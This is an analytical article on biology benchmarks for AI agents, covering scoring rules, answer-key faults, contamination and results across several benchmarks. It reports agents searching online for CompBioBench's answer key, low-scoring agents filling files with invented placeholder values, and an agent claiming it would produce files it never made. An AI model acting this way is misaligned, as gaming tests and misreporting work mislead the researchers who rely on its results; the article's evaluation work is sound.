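Scores from different columns aren't directly comparable. Opus 4.8 gained eight points on the human-solvable set between June and July, and the removal of three questions can't explain the whole gain. Even if the model had failed those three every time, dropping them would have raised its score only from 80.4% to 83.7%. Corrected answers, new settings or a fresh run could explain the rest, but the system card mentions only the removals. Comparing Mythos Preview's 82.6% with Opus 5's 90.1% would therefore overstate the newer model's progress, because part of the difference comes from the revision.

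### Reliability over repeated runs

The scores in the table are averages over repeated attempts, and very different agents can have the same average. An agent that always solves four questions out of ten and never solves the other six scores 40%, as does an agent with a 40% chance on every question. The second agent has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of solving a question at least once in five attempts, and a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of solving it all five times. Its developer could truthfully report a score of 92%, 40% or 1%, depending on whether the scoring rule requires one success, averages the attempts or requires five successes, while the first agent scores 40% under all three rules.

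Anthropic ran every question five times and asked Mythos Preview to analyse the results. Anthropic staff judged the analysis sound. Of the human-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% at least four times. Of the human-difficult questions it solved at least once, it solved 44% at least four times and another 44% only once or twice. For Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, the share solved at least four times fell further, from 75% to 22%.

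These percentages are based on very few questions. Opus 4.6 averaged 23.5% on the 23 harder ones, or 27 successes in 115 attempts. The published figures fit only one breakdown, in which it solved nine questions at least once, with four solved reliably, one solved three times, and four solved once or twice. The drop in reliability from the easier set is still unlikely to be chance. If Opus 4.6 solved hard questions as reliably as easy ones, it would have less than a 1% chance of reliably solving four or fewer of the nine.

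Mythos Preview's commentary describes wins on the harder set as "often lucky reasoning paths", which is only partly right. Opus 4.6 solved nine of the 23 questions at least once, and it solved four of those nine four or more times. If it had had the same 23.5% chance on every question, it would have solved under 2% of the nine that often. It therefore seems to have had a dependable method for a few hard questions and to have found the answers to several others by luck.

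One success in five attempts is of little use to a scientist who doesn't know the answer, because they can't tell which attempt is right. Agreement between attempts helps somewhat. When Opus 4.6 was unsure, it often made a similar check within a single attempt by trying several methods and choosing the answer they converged on, but methods that share a mistake can agree on a wrong answer.

### CompBioBench

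While Anthropic was finishing its article, researchers at Genentech and Roche released CompBioBench, a benchmark based on much the same idea. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* (Nair, Gunsalus and colleagues, 2026) describes its 100 tasks, each with a single correct answer. For some tasks, the researchers hide facts by scrambling or removing the descriptive records of a real dataset, as in BioMysteryBench. For others, they hide facts in artificial or altered data, so they know the answer because they put it there. Agents start with almost no software and have to fetch the tools and files they need.

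K-Dense (2026), a company that sells an AI research agent, counts 27 tasks that involve recovering removed records and 26 that use artificial or altered data. The other 47 cover routine analysis, retrieving information and operating software, so about half the benchmark has little to do with solving a mystery.

In the original tests, GPT-5.4 scored 83%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 82% and Opus 4.6 81%, each in its own developer's harness. The newer Opus 4.7 scored 78%. The order changed on the hardest questions, where Opus 4.6 scored 69%, GPT-5.4 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49%. Anthropic saw a similarity between these figures and its own results on BioMysteryBench. The general pattern matches, but Opus 4.6 averages only about 65% over BioMysteryBench's 99 questions. The two sets of hard questions also aren't equivalent, since BioMysteryBench's are those that a panel of experts failed.

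By September, the top scores on CompBioBench were close to the maximum. K-Dense ran three models in its own harness, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94%, GPT-5.6 Sol 92% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 81%. Each score comes from a single run on 100 questions, so the top two are effectively tied.

One question from that test shows that a hidden fact can still be hard to establish. The agents received a table of results from a genome-wide study, with its source removed, and had to name the publication. DeepSeek recognised the trait from the genes involved, found the best-known study of it and stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same paper within 15 minutes but rejected it because the numbers didn't match. After almost two hours it found a table in a different paper that matched the file's positions row for row. Gemini compared the file with a series of published datasets and chose a third study whose tables overlapped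 with it. K-Dense doesn't know which answer is right. Large genetic studies often reuse each other's data, so more than one paper may contain much of the same table.

CompBioBench grades by exact match, which can also be too strict. On another question, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the same long analysis and got counts that differed by 41, or about 0.14%. Exact matching can't distinguish a small technical variation from a real mistake.

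The agents in K-Dense's runs also looked for the answer key. Gemini made 135 searches, on 51 of the 100 questions, that quoted file names, the label of the test run or whole sentences from the question. DeepSeek made 54 such searches and GPT-5.6 Sol made 13, some aimed directly at the benchmark's web pages. None of the agents found the answers, because Genentech keeps them private. That protection may weaken. Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* warns that people have put records of solved tasks online and tells entrants to keep their agents away from those records.

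### Are the models superhuman?

Anthropic correctly reports that its latest models solved many problems that a panel of experts could not, but this is easy to achieve on the harder set. The set contains only questions the panel failed, so the panel's score is zero by construction and any correct answer beats it. Haiku 4.5 beat the panel with 5.2%. A sixth expert would probably have beaten it too, since if one expert in five can solve a question, five experts will all fail it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%). The Decoder also leaves open whether a larger or different panel could have solved some of the 23 questions.

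Selecting questions that experts fail also selects faulty ones, much as the filter in Humanity's Last Exam did. Anthropic has now withdrawn 10 of the 27 questions that its experts could not solve, compared with 3 of the 76 that an expert solved, counting removals both before and after publication. Some of the remaining 17 may have no findable answer. Anthropic concedes that if neither people nor models ever solve a question, nobody can be certain whether it is impossible or just extremely difficult.

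Seventeen questions are also too few for fine comparisons, as each is worth 5.9 points. Sonnet 5 scored 34.1% on them in July and 39.4% in the later test with limited internet access, although the restrictions should, if anything, have made the task harder. Anthropic regards such differences as noise. If so, the table can't show whether Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1 is better at hard questions. The rise from 23.5% for Opus 4.6 to roughly 50% for Opus 5 is large enough that it probably reflects real improvement. The error bars in Anthropic's April charts reflect variation between attempts at the same questions but not the luck in which questions were chosen, so they understate the uncertainty about performance on hard questions in general.

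Recall of published data is a more serious worry. The datasets come from existing repositories, so a model may have read about the underlying experiments during training. CASP, the competition in predicting protein structures, avoids this by using structures that nobody has published yet. In BioMysteryBench, some recall is legitimate expertise. Opus 4.6 solved some of the harder questions by combining its analysis with broad knowledge of biological mechanisms, where a human expert would have had to combine several databases. Remembering which gene a particular laboratory disabled doesn't show that expertise, but a grader who sees only the final answer can't tell the two kinds of recall apart.

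The answers are now public too. A web page titled *BioMysteryBench problems (99)* lists every question with its grading rubric. Limiting internet access left Claude's scores within noise of the earlier ones, so looking up answers during the test probably wasn't inflating them much. But limiting access doesn't stop a model from using answers it saw in training. Anthropic released the benchmark at the end of April 2026, just before Opus 5's knowledge cutoff of May 2026. The licence restricts training on the questions, but outsiders can't verify that every developer has complied.

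Anthropic also wrote the benchmark, ran it and graded its own models, which is a conflict of interest. Vals AI provides an outside check. It used a harness called Terminus 2, an OpenAI model as the judge and a limit of four hours per question, and it counted refusals as failures. Its published error counts imply that it ran the 90 revised questions. Opus 5 scored 79.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 71.1%, a gap of 8.2 points. In Anthropic's own tests with limited internet access, their combined scores across its two sets were 83.9% and 75.3%, a gap of 8.6 points. Both models did worse in the Vals AI test by about the same amount, so there is no sign that Anthropic's grading favoured Claude over this rival.

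Newer models have since reached similar scores. In the November edition of Vals AI's ranking, Sonnet 5.5 leads with 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6%, and the top five models are within two points of each other, a gap of less than two questions. Sonnet 5.5 cost $2.95 per question and GPT-6.1 Sol $0.37, so the leading models now differ far more in price than in accuracy.

The whole benchmark gives better evidence of high ability. At least one expert solved 73 of the 90 revised questions, or 81%. In a single attempt, Opus 5 answered an average of about 82% correctly by Anthropic's figures and 79% by Vals AI's. One run of the model therefore does roughly as well as a panel of up to five experts would if a question counted as solved whenever any of them got it right. The model is very likely better than the average expert at this kind of puzzle, though not better than the best expert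 for each question.

Someone relying on the model would still have to notice when it is wrong. Disagreement within a panel at least shows that the answer is in doubt. Vals AI examined the final messages of failed attempts and found that the models overwhelmingly gave a confident wrong answer instead of expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's models were more likely than the others to remain unsure or to end without a definite answer.

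## Simulated data that test analytical judgement

Recorded facts, such as which gene a researcher disabled, make reliable answer keys. But biologists often want an estimate, such as how much a gene variant raises the risk of a disease. To make one, they decide which samples to exclude, which errors to correct for and which statistical model to use. A benchmark that tests those decisions needs an answer key that doesn't penalise reasonable choices.

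### How grading errors compound

Suppose an analysis involves six such decisions, and at each one a careful analyst has a 10% chance of making a defensible choice that the author of the answer key didn't consider. If these chances are independent and every such choice changes the final number, an analyst who makes no mistakes passes only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. With thirteen decisions, the pass rate falls to 25%. Longer analyses would then seem harder even if they required no more scientific skill.

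The score alone can't show whether an agent chose badly or the answer key rejected sound choices. An agent that makes a sound choice 80% of the time at each step would pass 26% of six-step tasks with a perfect answer key (0.8⁶), but only 14% if the key rejected a tenth of its sound choices at each step (0.72⁶). A weaker agent that chose well 72% of the time would also pass 14% with a perfect key.

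Li and Ho (2026) call this effect "natural attrition" in *GeneBench-Pro* and argue that it distorts many biology benchmarks built on real historical data. They don't estimate its size in any of these benchmarks, so the 10% here is only an illustration.

### One defensible answer

Li and Ho's GeneBench-Pro, which OpenAI released in June 2026, uses simulated data. For each of its 129 problems, they start from a type of analysis common in the literature and write a program that generates a suitable dataset. They therefore know what causes what in the data and can add complications such as faulty measurements or a biased choice of whom to test. Most of the problems are in genetics, and the rest cover areas such as cancer and the study of proteins.

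The agent gets the data files, standard analysis software and a short prompt, but no internet access. The prompt defines the quantity to estimate without explaining how to estimate it. It also falsely states that the data came from a real experiment and that the quality of the agent's reasoning will count towards its grade. The data are simulated, and a program checks only the numbers. Li and Ho presumably want agents to treat the problem as real work.

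Several methods look reasonable at first, but something in the data or the prompt is supposed to rule out all but one. Each problem has 3 to 13 decision points, with a median of six. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026), the benchmark's first version, counts a decision point only if a plausible wrong choice would materially change the later analysis or the answer, and a careful analyst could find the right choice from the files. Opening a file or fine-tuning a setting doesn't count.

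Before accepting a problem, Li and Ho run plausible wrong analyses on it and check that the results miss the correct answer by a clear margin. They also try to ensure that small differences in a cutoff don't change whether an answer passes. The answer key contains the number that the right method gives on the released files. This number may differ from the value used to generate the files, just as a fair coin may land heads 53 times in 100 tosses, and nobody could recover the original value exactly from the data.

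### The carrier-screening example

OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro Case Study* (2026) works through one of the ten public problems, which is about an invented disease gene. A child gets the disease only by inheriting a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. Screening misses some carriers (people with one faulty copy), so a person who tests negative still has some risk of being one. The agent has to work out this residual risk for a person of African ancestry, and then the risk that a child of that person and a partner from a given list would have the disease.

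The files contain raw test measurements for 800 screened adults, half of African and half of European ancestry. They also include a list of 500 possible partners, only 179 of whom have been tested, and 2,320 control samples whose true status is known.

The agent first turns the raw measurements into positive and negative results. There are three types of faulty copy: a change in one DNA letter, a deletion, and an inherited stretch of DNA identified by two markers. Similar DNA elsewhere in the genome can produce a false deletion signal, so the agent has to use a quality score to filter out suspicious signals. It also has to count the two markers as a single faulty copy, and only if they are on the same copy of the chromosome. The correct analysis gives 44 positives among the 400 adults of African ancestry, 31 of them for the deletion.

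Calibration comes next, because many of those 31 people aren't carriers. The controls show that, in this group, the test detects 52% of real deletions and wrongly reports a deletion in 5% of non-carriers. About 90% of the group are non-carriers, so false positives account for 0.045 of the 0.0775 (31 in 400) who test positive for the deletion. Dividing the remaining 0.0325 by 0.52 gives a true deletion frequency of 0.0625. Adding the other two types, corrected in the same way, gives a total carrier frequency of 0.1003.

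The agent can then calculate how many carriers the test misses. The test misses 48% of deletions, or 0.0300 of the group, and missed cases of the other two types bring the total to 0.0353. Since 89% of the group test negative, someone with a negative result has a 0.0353 / 0.89, or 0.0396, chance of being a carrier. Missed deletions account for about 85% of that risk.

The partner frequency needs a different correction, because the tested partners aren't a random sample of the list. The agent sorts all 500 partners into 16 groups by ancestry, family history, site and wave of data collection. It estimates the carrier rate in each group from the partners who were tested, then weights each rate by the group's share of the full list, which gives 0.2792.

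If both parents are carriers, their child has a one in four chance of inheriting both faulty copies. The final risk is therefore:

1/4 × 0.03964 × 0.2792 = 0.00277, or about 1 in 360

OpenAI also published the results of 29 incorrect analyses. The table shows eight of them.

| Analysis | Step where it goes wrong | Residual risk | Partner frequency | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method | – | 0.0396 | 0.2792 | 0.00277 |
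| Accept false deletion signals | Raw calls | 0.0560 | 0.2233 | 0.00312 |
| Count the two markers separately | Raw calls | 0.0230 | 0.2627 | 0.00151 |
| Use a stricter deletion cutoff | Raw calls | 0.0532 | 0.2151 | 0.00286 |
| Treat every positive as a carrier | Calibration | 0.0863 | 0.3257 | 0.00703 |
| Assume the test detects 95% of carriers | Calibration | 0.0037 | 0.1845 | 0.00017 |
| Estimate the rate for tested partners only | Partner frequency | 0.0396 | 0.2744 | 0.00272 |
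| Ignore the wave of data collection | Partner frequency | 0.0396 | 0.1414 | 0.00140 |
| Use one average detection rate for residual risk | Final calculation | 0.0302 | 0.2792 | 0.00211 |

Some of these mistakes would matter a great deal in a clinic. For example, an analyst who assumed 95% detection without checking the controls would tell the couple their risk was about 1 in 5,800.

The agent must report the three numbers in the table and the carrier frequency in each ancestry group, and all five must be close to the key. Grading all five matters because the final risk can be right by accident. The key allows an error of 0.0001 in the final risk, so three of the 29 wrong analyses, including two in the table, would pass if only that number were graded. With the stricter deletion cutoff, the residual risk is about a third too high and the partner frequency is about a quarter too low, so the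 two errors nearly cancel in the final risk.

The stricter cutoff is also the most debatable failure in the table. A stricter test misses more carriers, so a higher residual risk may be the right answer for that version of the test. The prompt doesn't specify a cutoff. OpenAI says this one filters out too much evidence, but the case study doesn't give its value, so readers can't judge whether a careful analyst might have chosen it.

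The partner frequency has a similar weakness. One of the 16 groups contains 130 of the 500 partners, but only six of those 130 have been tested. One more positive result among the six would raise the overall frequency by roughly 0.04, and the answer key allows an error of only 0.003. Many statisticians would borrow information from similar groups rather than rely on six tests alone, which could easily put their answer outside that limit. None of OpenAI's 29 alternatives tests that approach.

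The European carrier frequency is graded against the files rather than the simulation's true value. The simulation put 32 carriers among the 400 adults of European ancestry, a frequency of 0.0800. The key gives 0.0773 and allows an error of 0.002, so an agent that reported the true frequency would fail. This is reasonable, because the files don't contain enough information to work out the true frequency.

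### What reviewers found in draft problems

Answer keys for simulated data can still contain mistakes. Eleven outside experts, ranging from graduate students to professors, reviewed 84 draft problems. Li and Ho withdrew two because of fatal faults and kept the other 82. They describe eight of those that needed changes but don't report the total.

One task was to use LD score regression, a standard method, to estimate how far two traits share genetic causes. The reviewer found that the answer key came from a cruder calculation with the wrong number of genetic variants, so an agent that used LD score regression correctly could have failed. Li and Ho replaced the calculation. In another task, a reviewer traced an implausibly low correlation between parents and children to a faulty formula in the simulator, which Li and Ho then rebuilt.

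Other answer keys excluded good methods. One problem required the solver to assign each stretch of DNA to a single ancestral population. A reviewer pointed out that an analyst could reasonably record the uncertainty instead, for example by giving a stretch an 80% chance of coming from one population. The grader now accepts both approaches.

Some fixes made the prompt more specific. In a problem about which variants lie on the same chromosome copy, two sequencing technologies gave contradictory evidence, so Li and Ho told the solver which one to use. This made the answer unique, but the solver no longer had to decide which measurement to trust, which is the kind of judgement the benchmark is meant to test.

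The other 47 problems had no outside review. If many of them had faulty answer keys, agents should do worse on them, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the best-scoring standard model, passed 34.1% of attempts on the unreviewed problems and 25.7% on the reviewed ones. This is only weak evidence that faulty keys are uncommon, because Li and Ho didn't choose the reviewed problems at random and also asked the reviewers how to make them harder.

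Because the reviewers saw the intended solution, they could judge whether it was defensible but not whether an expert would reach it unaided. Li and Ho report no human baseline, probably because of the expert time required. According to OpenAI, reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, so even at the low end, one attempt at all 129 problems would take about 2,600 hours.

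### Scores

The table gives each model's score at its best reasoning setting, averaged over up to ten attempts per problem (five for Claude). All the scores come from OpenAI's own tests. The last column covers 50 problems that OpenAI keeps private but has shared with the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model | All 129 problems | Problems never solved | Held-out 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 77.5% | 3.2% |
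| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 67.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 64.3% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 45.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% | 70.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 67.4% | 4.8% |

OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a more intensive "Pro" mode, which raised its score to 31.5%. Guessing contributes almost nothing to these scores because an agent has to get every required number within a narrow range, so a pass is strong evidence of a sound analysis. A failure is harder to interpret, because an agent that makes one mistake at the last step gets the same zero as one that goes wrong at the first. Li and Ho may add partial credit in later versions.

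GPT-5.6 Sol's successes were concentrated in certain problems. If it had a 28.7% chance of solving each problem, it would fail all ten attempts on only about four of the 129. It failed all ten on 59, and solved 39 at least half the time. It seems to have dependable methods for some kinds of analysis and none for others. Its results provide no evidence that the intended answers to the 59 unsolved problems can be found from the files, although another model may have found them.

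Scores depended heavily on the reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7% with no extended reasoning and 28.7% with the most. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 10.1% at its second-highest setting to 16.0% at its highest. Someone who tested either model at a lower reasoning setting would seriously underestimate it.

OpenAI used its own models to find problems that were too easy, which could put those models at a disadvantage, much as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam did. Between April and June, Li and Ho redesigned 54 problems and added 29, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 25.0% on the first version to 12.0% on GeneBench-Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell, from 11.2% to 3.1%, a proportionally larger drop, so the changes didn't hurt only GPT models. OpenAI points out that no rival model outscored the GPT model available when the rival was released. Bias is still possible, because the GPT models' lead might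 have been larger or smaller on another company's problems.

The held-out set lets an outside firm test models on problems they are unlikely to have seen in training. OpenAI deliberately chose relatively difficult problems for this set, so the lower scores in the last column aren't a sign of contamination in the rest of the benchmark. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its main index in October, it based the science score on two other benchmarks. GeneBench-Pro also isn't among the additional tests listed in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

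OpenAI's scores date from June, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI predicted then that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of 2026, so current systems may do better than the reported pass rate of less than a third.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Li and Ho also read a selection of the short explanations that agents submit with their answers. They report that in many failures, the agent noticed a warning sign in the data but treated it as something to clean up rather than as a reason to change the rest of the analysis. They call this the "notice-act gap".

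In one example, the models had to work out how a gene variant affects the amount of a protein. The laboratory measured six fragments of the protein, but the variant distorted the measurement of some of them. GPT-5.5 removed four faulty calibration runs, corrected for differences between laboratory plates and averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar corrections but also checked how each fragment responded to the variant. Two didn't fit the pattern, so it averaged only the other four.

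This example supports the claim only in part. GPT-5.5 clearly noticed the faulty runs, but the two odd fragments don't appear in the published extract, so the model may never have looked for them. More generally, Li and Ho chose which answers to compare, relied on agents' own summaries and don't say how often the pattern occurred. By contrast, Lex Flagel, one of the outside reviewers, thought that most agents failed on discrepancies in the data and "aren't cautious enough about data issues", which sounds more like a failure to notice.

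When an agent reports a warning sign and then ignores it, a supervising scientist who reads the report can still ask what the sign means for the result. The scientist has to find the problem independently if the agent never notices the sign.

The gap also depends on which models are being compared. In April, Li and Ho described GPT-5.5 as better than GPT-5.4 at turning a warning into a decision. In June, GPT-5.5 was the model that failed to do this. A better test would be to point out the warning sign and see whether the agent can then finish the analysis. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) used hints in a small test with real laboratory records. They found that agents often knew enough to choose the right next experiment but rarely did so without a hint.

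### SciGym's simulated laboratory

Unlike GeneBench-Pro, which supplies the data, SciGym simulates a laboratory in which the agent chooses the experiments. Duan, Lu and colleagues built it from 350 published mathematical models of biological systems, such as chains of chemical reactions in a cell (*Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, 2025).

Duan and colleagues give the agent a list of the substances in a system but remove the reactions that connect them. They also replace the substances' names with random codes so that the agent can't rely on remembering the published model. The agent can change the starting amount of any substance, and the simulator returns the amount of every substance over time. The agent analyses the results, chooses another experiment and eventually proposes a full set of reactions. It has up to 20 rounds.

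One score measures whether the agent identified which substances affect each other, and another measures how many individual reactions it recovered. A third compares the behaviour of the proposed system with that of the real one. Using all three is sensible because different sets of reactions can produce similar curves, so an agent may predict a system's behaviour well while being wrong about how it works.

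Duan and colleagues tested six models on the 137 smallest systems, each with fewer than ten reactions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. About 38% of the reactions it proposed were correct, and it found about 32% of the real ones. When it also had to identify the substances that speed up or slow down each reaction, these figures fell to about 21% and 17%. Such substances are hard to detect because the reaction doesn't use them up, so their amounts stay the same. To find one, the agent has to change its amount and see whether other substances start to change faster or slower.

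All the models did worse as systems became more complex. They also tended to propose reactions that matched the experiments they had run but failed to predict what would happen from new starting amounts. The models tested are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. But SciGym still measures whether an agent with a poor theory runs an experiment that would expose it, which GeneBench-Pro does not measure.

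### Simulated problems and real ones

Skill on simulated data may not carry over to real data. A simulation includes only the complications its designers thought of, and its files contain evidence of each one that affects the answer. An agent can therefore do well by assuming that every oddity is a clue. In real data, many oddities are irrelevant, and some serious errors leave no trace. SciGym's agents can also see the exact amount of every substance, which real experiments rarely allow. Li and Ho acknowledge that they don't try to reproduce the missing documentation, the scale or the peculiarities of real studies.

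Several reviewers found the problems realistic. Alexander Strudwick Young, a geneticist at UCLA, thought that a graduate student would struggle with them without repeated feedback from an experienced supervisor. But scores on realistic problems may not predict performance on real data. Duan and colleagues expect the skills SciGym measures to carry over to real research, but this has yet to be tested.

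Comparing model rankings gives a rough check on whether results on simulated data carry over to real data. On the hardest questions in BioMysteryBench, which uses real data, Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5.6 Sol, the reverse of their order on GeneBench-Pro. The gap was only about two questions out of 17, and Opus 4.8 had freer internet access. The benchmarks also differ in that BioMysteryBench rewards broad biological knowledge, and on each benchmark, the developer's own model scored higher. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that the best model on simulated analyses will also be the best on real ones.

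Making every problem answerable also limits what GeneBench-Pro can test. OpenAI says the benchmark tests "research taste", including the judgement of which questions the data can support. But Li and Ho designed every problem so that its data can support the question, so an agent never has to conclude that the evidence is too weak, or that two sound methods disagree and a biologist should see both results. When 174 teams of ecologists analysed the same real datasets, their conclusions varied widely, and an honest summary would be a range. GeneBench-Pro would mark a range as wrong, so an agent could score well on it while giving biologists precise answers that their data don't justify.

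## Reproducing the analysis of a published study

The answer to each GeneBench-Pro problem is a few numbers. A published study starts from raw data that can fill a laptop's disk, and it usually involves a chain of analyses in which later ones use files that earlier ones produced. If the researchers shared both their raw data and their results files, a benchmark author can give an agent the raw data and use the results files as the answer key.

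Edison Scientific, a company that develops AI agents for research, built BixBench3 this way and released it in August 2026. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) models its 20 tasks on how a scientist delegates work. The scientist chooses the question and the main methods, and the agent carries out the analysis. The agent must hand over data files, 4 to 14 per task and 138 in total, rather than answer questions about data as in the original BixBench.

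### From raw data to finished files

Each task comes from one study. The prompt describes the computer and its software, states the research objective, gives guidance on methods and lists the files to produce. The raw data average 67 GB per task, with a maximum of 241 GB. The agent has 24 hours on a machine with 32 processors.

One task is about the gene *tcer-1* in the roundworm *C. elegans*. The agent gets raw RNA sequencing data from normal worms and from two strains that lack a working copy of the gene, with three samples of each. One set of files records how active each gene is, and another records small RNAs, some of which silence genes. The agent measures both, finds what changed at least twofold in both mutant strains, and looks for genes whose silencing RNAs fell while their own activity rose. It must save 14 files, from full tables of counts to short lists of affected genes.

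The prompt specifies most of the method, including the programs (often with version numbers), the reference genome and the statistical cutoff, as well as the column headings. Agents can install software and read manuals online. A second model reviews requests for other web pages and blocks pages that could reveal the answers, such as the original paper.

### How a program grades a file

A program compares each file with the original on one or more measures and multiplies the results. For a table of gene counts, it checks whether the rows (genes) and columns (samples) match the original's and how closely the numbers agree.

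The program measures how well the rows match with an F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra entries. If the original has 100 genes and the agent's file has 90 of them plus 10 others, the F1 score is 2 × 90 / (100 + 100), or 0.90. The program compares the numbers using Lin's concordance coefficient, which equals 1 only when the two sets of values are identical. If an agent doubled every count, an ordinary correlation would still be perfect, but the concordance would fall below 0.8. Koch and colleagues put some values on a logarithmic scale first, which reduces this penalty.

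Multiplying the three scores makes the test strict. The threshold is 0.80, so a file that scores 0.92 on each measure fails with 0.78 overall, while one that scores 0.93 on each passes with 0.80.

To set that threshold, Koch and colleagues asked specialists to rate 25 files from 1 to 5, where 4 meant that a file differed from the original in ways that didn't change its main interpretation. The pass mark is the average score of the files rated 4 or 5, which was 0.80. This is strict, because some files that the specialists considered good enough almost certainly scored below that average. Some files with lower ratings may also have scored above it, since ratings and scores were strongly but not perfectly correlated (0.76). All 25 files came from one model, GLM-5.2, so the threshold is a rough guide to whether a file is usable.

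A task's score is the share of its files that pass, and a model's score is its average score over the 20 tasks. A file in a four-file task therefore counts 3.5 times as much as one of the 14 files in the roundworm task.

### Scores

Koch and colleagues tested 13 models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.48, Kimi K3 0.47, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both 0.46. Each model had only one attempt at each task, so these four are effectively tied. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came last with 0.00.

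Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41, largely because it broke the formatting rules in three tasks. In one, it replaced the required column names with its own, and the grading program treated those columns as missing. Without those three tasks, it would have scored 0.455, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.458. A scientist could fix a column name in a minute, but the mistake would stop an automated pipeline that expected the original name.

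Edison Scientific has since added newer models to its public ranking. By mid-October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 0.523, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.515 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.502. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol's August result is smaller than the 0.05 a model would gain by fully solving one more of the 20 tasks.

Scores fell sharply on the largest datasets. The 13 models averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB, and 0.10 above 100 GB. Koch and colleagues suggest that large datasets and long chains of analysis give early errors more time to accumulate. The time limit offers a simpler explanation for the effect of size, because an agent that spends ten hours processing the wrong file may not have time to start again. Models also did worse in some fields, such as neuroscience, and 20 tasks are too few to separate the effects of size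 and subject.

The results by depth, meaning the number of analysis steps between the raw data and a file, are less consistent with the idea that errors accumulate.

| Depth | Typical file | Number of files | Average share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts for each gene | 56 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Genes whose activity changed | 44 | 0.44 |
| 3 or more | Biological pathways affected | 38 | 0.24 |

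Files at depth 2 pass more often than the depth-1 files they are made from, which is the opposite of what we would expect if errors simply accumulated. Some errors may cancel out. For example, an agent that doubled every count could fail on the table of counts and still get the ratio between mutant and normal worms exactly right. The files at each depth also come from different mixtures of studies, so comparing depths doesn't isolate the effect of an extra step.

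### Time and cost

An average attempt took 6.8 hours, cost $43 and used 102 million tokens (word fragments), mostly because the model reread its own earlier work. The longest attempts ran for the full 24 hours, and the most expensive cost $525. At the average price, one attempt at all 20 tasks costs about $860, and the whole experiment cost about $11,000, which may explain why each model attempted each task only once.

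Higher spending didn't reliably lead to better results. Average costs ranged from $0.35 to $129.14 per task, and the best scores came from models in the middle of that range. Kimi K3 cost about 58% less than models with similar scores. In the October ranking, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored nearly the same, though Opus 5.5 cost $42 per task and Gemini 4 Argon cost $59.

### How attempts fail

Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review every attempt and label any of ten types of failure it found. Models with more labels had much lower scores (a correlation of −0.92), but this is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5.5 saw each attempt's grades, which may have led it to look harder for faults in attempts with low grades. Some failures also lower the score by definition. For example, an agent that stops early leaves at least one file missing, and a missing file scores zero.

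Two types of failure were about twice as common in the lowest-scoring attempts as in attempts overall: stopping early, and repeating nearly the same failing command without working out why it failed. Among the 65 best attempts, only one stopped early and none kept repeating a failing command. Good agents presumably run into broken software too, so much of their advantage may come from changing their approach after an error. Choosing the wrong settings for the right method was less common in the lowest-scoring attempts, probably because an agent has to get a program running before it can misconfigure it.

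Some low-scoring agents filled the required files with invented or placeholder values. These files can look complete until someone compares them with real results.

An agent's account of its own work can be equally misleading. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of biological image analysis, describes an agent that promised in its last message to continue automatically and produce the required files. The harness then closed, and the main results file never appeared. Another agent counted one eighth as many cell nuclei as the reference because it had merged neighbouring ones. It had saved 27 images that would have revealed the mistake but never opened them. A model judge rated the procedure sound in both attempts.

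### What a prescribed method leaves out

Comparing files works only if the agent uses the original study's method. An agent that used a different but equally valid program could produce slightly different counts and fail, so Koch and colleagues prescribe the method. They acknowledge that BixBench3 therefore tests whether agents can carry out a plan, but not whether agents can choose which questions or analyses are worth pursuing.

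The benchmark also inherits any mistakes in the original studies. Koch and colleagues cite 16 of the 20 studies as preprints, which may not have passed peer review. An agent that correctly followed the written method would fail if the original researchers had departed slightly from it. Koch and colleagues report no human baseline, so nobody knows how close to 1.00 a skilled bioinformatician would get with the same instructions.

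*FlowBench*, a preprint from June 2026, suggests how much the guidance helps. Alina Kurjan and Adam Cribbs of Entelo Bio asked 23 models to plan analyses. Most models scored at or near 100% when the prompt named the programs to use, but every model scored between 44% and 57% when the prompt gave only the biological goal and the data.

Kurjan and Cribbs think models have a basic limit in inferring a suitable method, because the most expensive models did no better than the cheapest. But a plan passed only if it matched a combination of programs that the researchers had approved in advance, and all the models failed the same block of prompts. A list that omitted some valid combinations could produce both results. The drop is probably real, but its measured size depends on how complete the list is.

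### Asking for the conclusion instead

Two benchmarks from the biology software company LatchBio let the agent choose its method and grade only its scientific conclusion. SpatialBench-Long has 24 tasks on spatial biology, which maps where in a tissue genes are active. scBench-Long has 21 tasks on gene activity and related measurements in individual cells. The agent gets raw or nearly raw data and must answer with terms from a fixed vocabulary, so a program can grade the conclusion whichever method the agent used.

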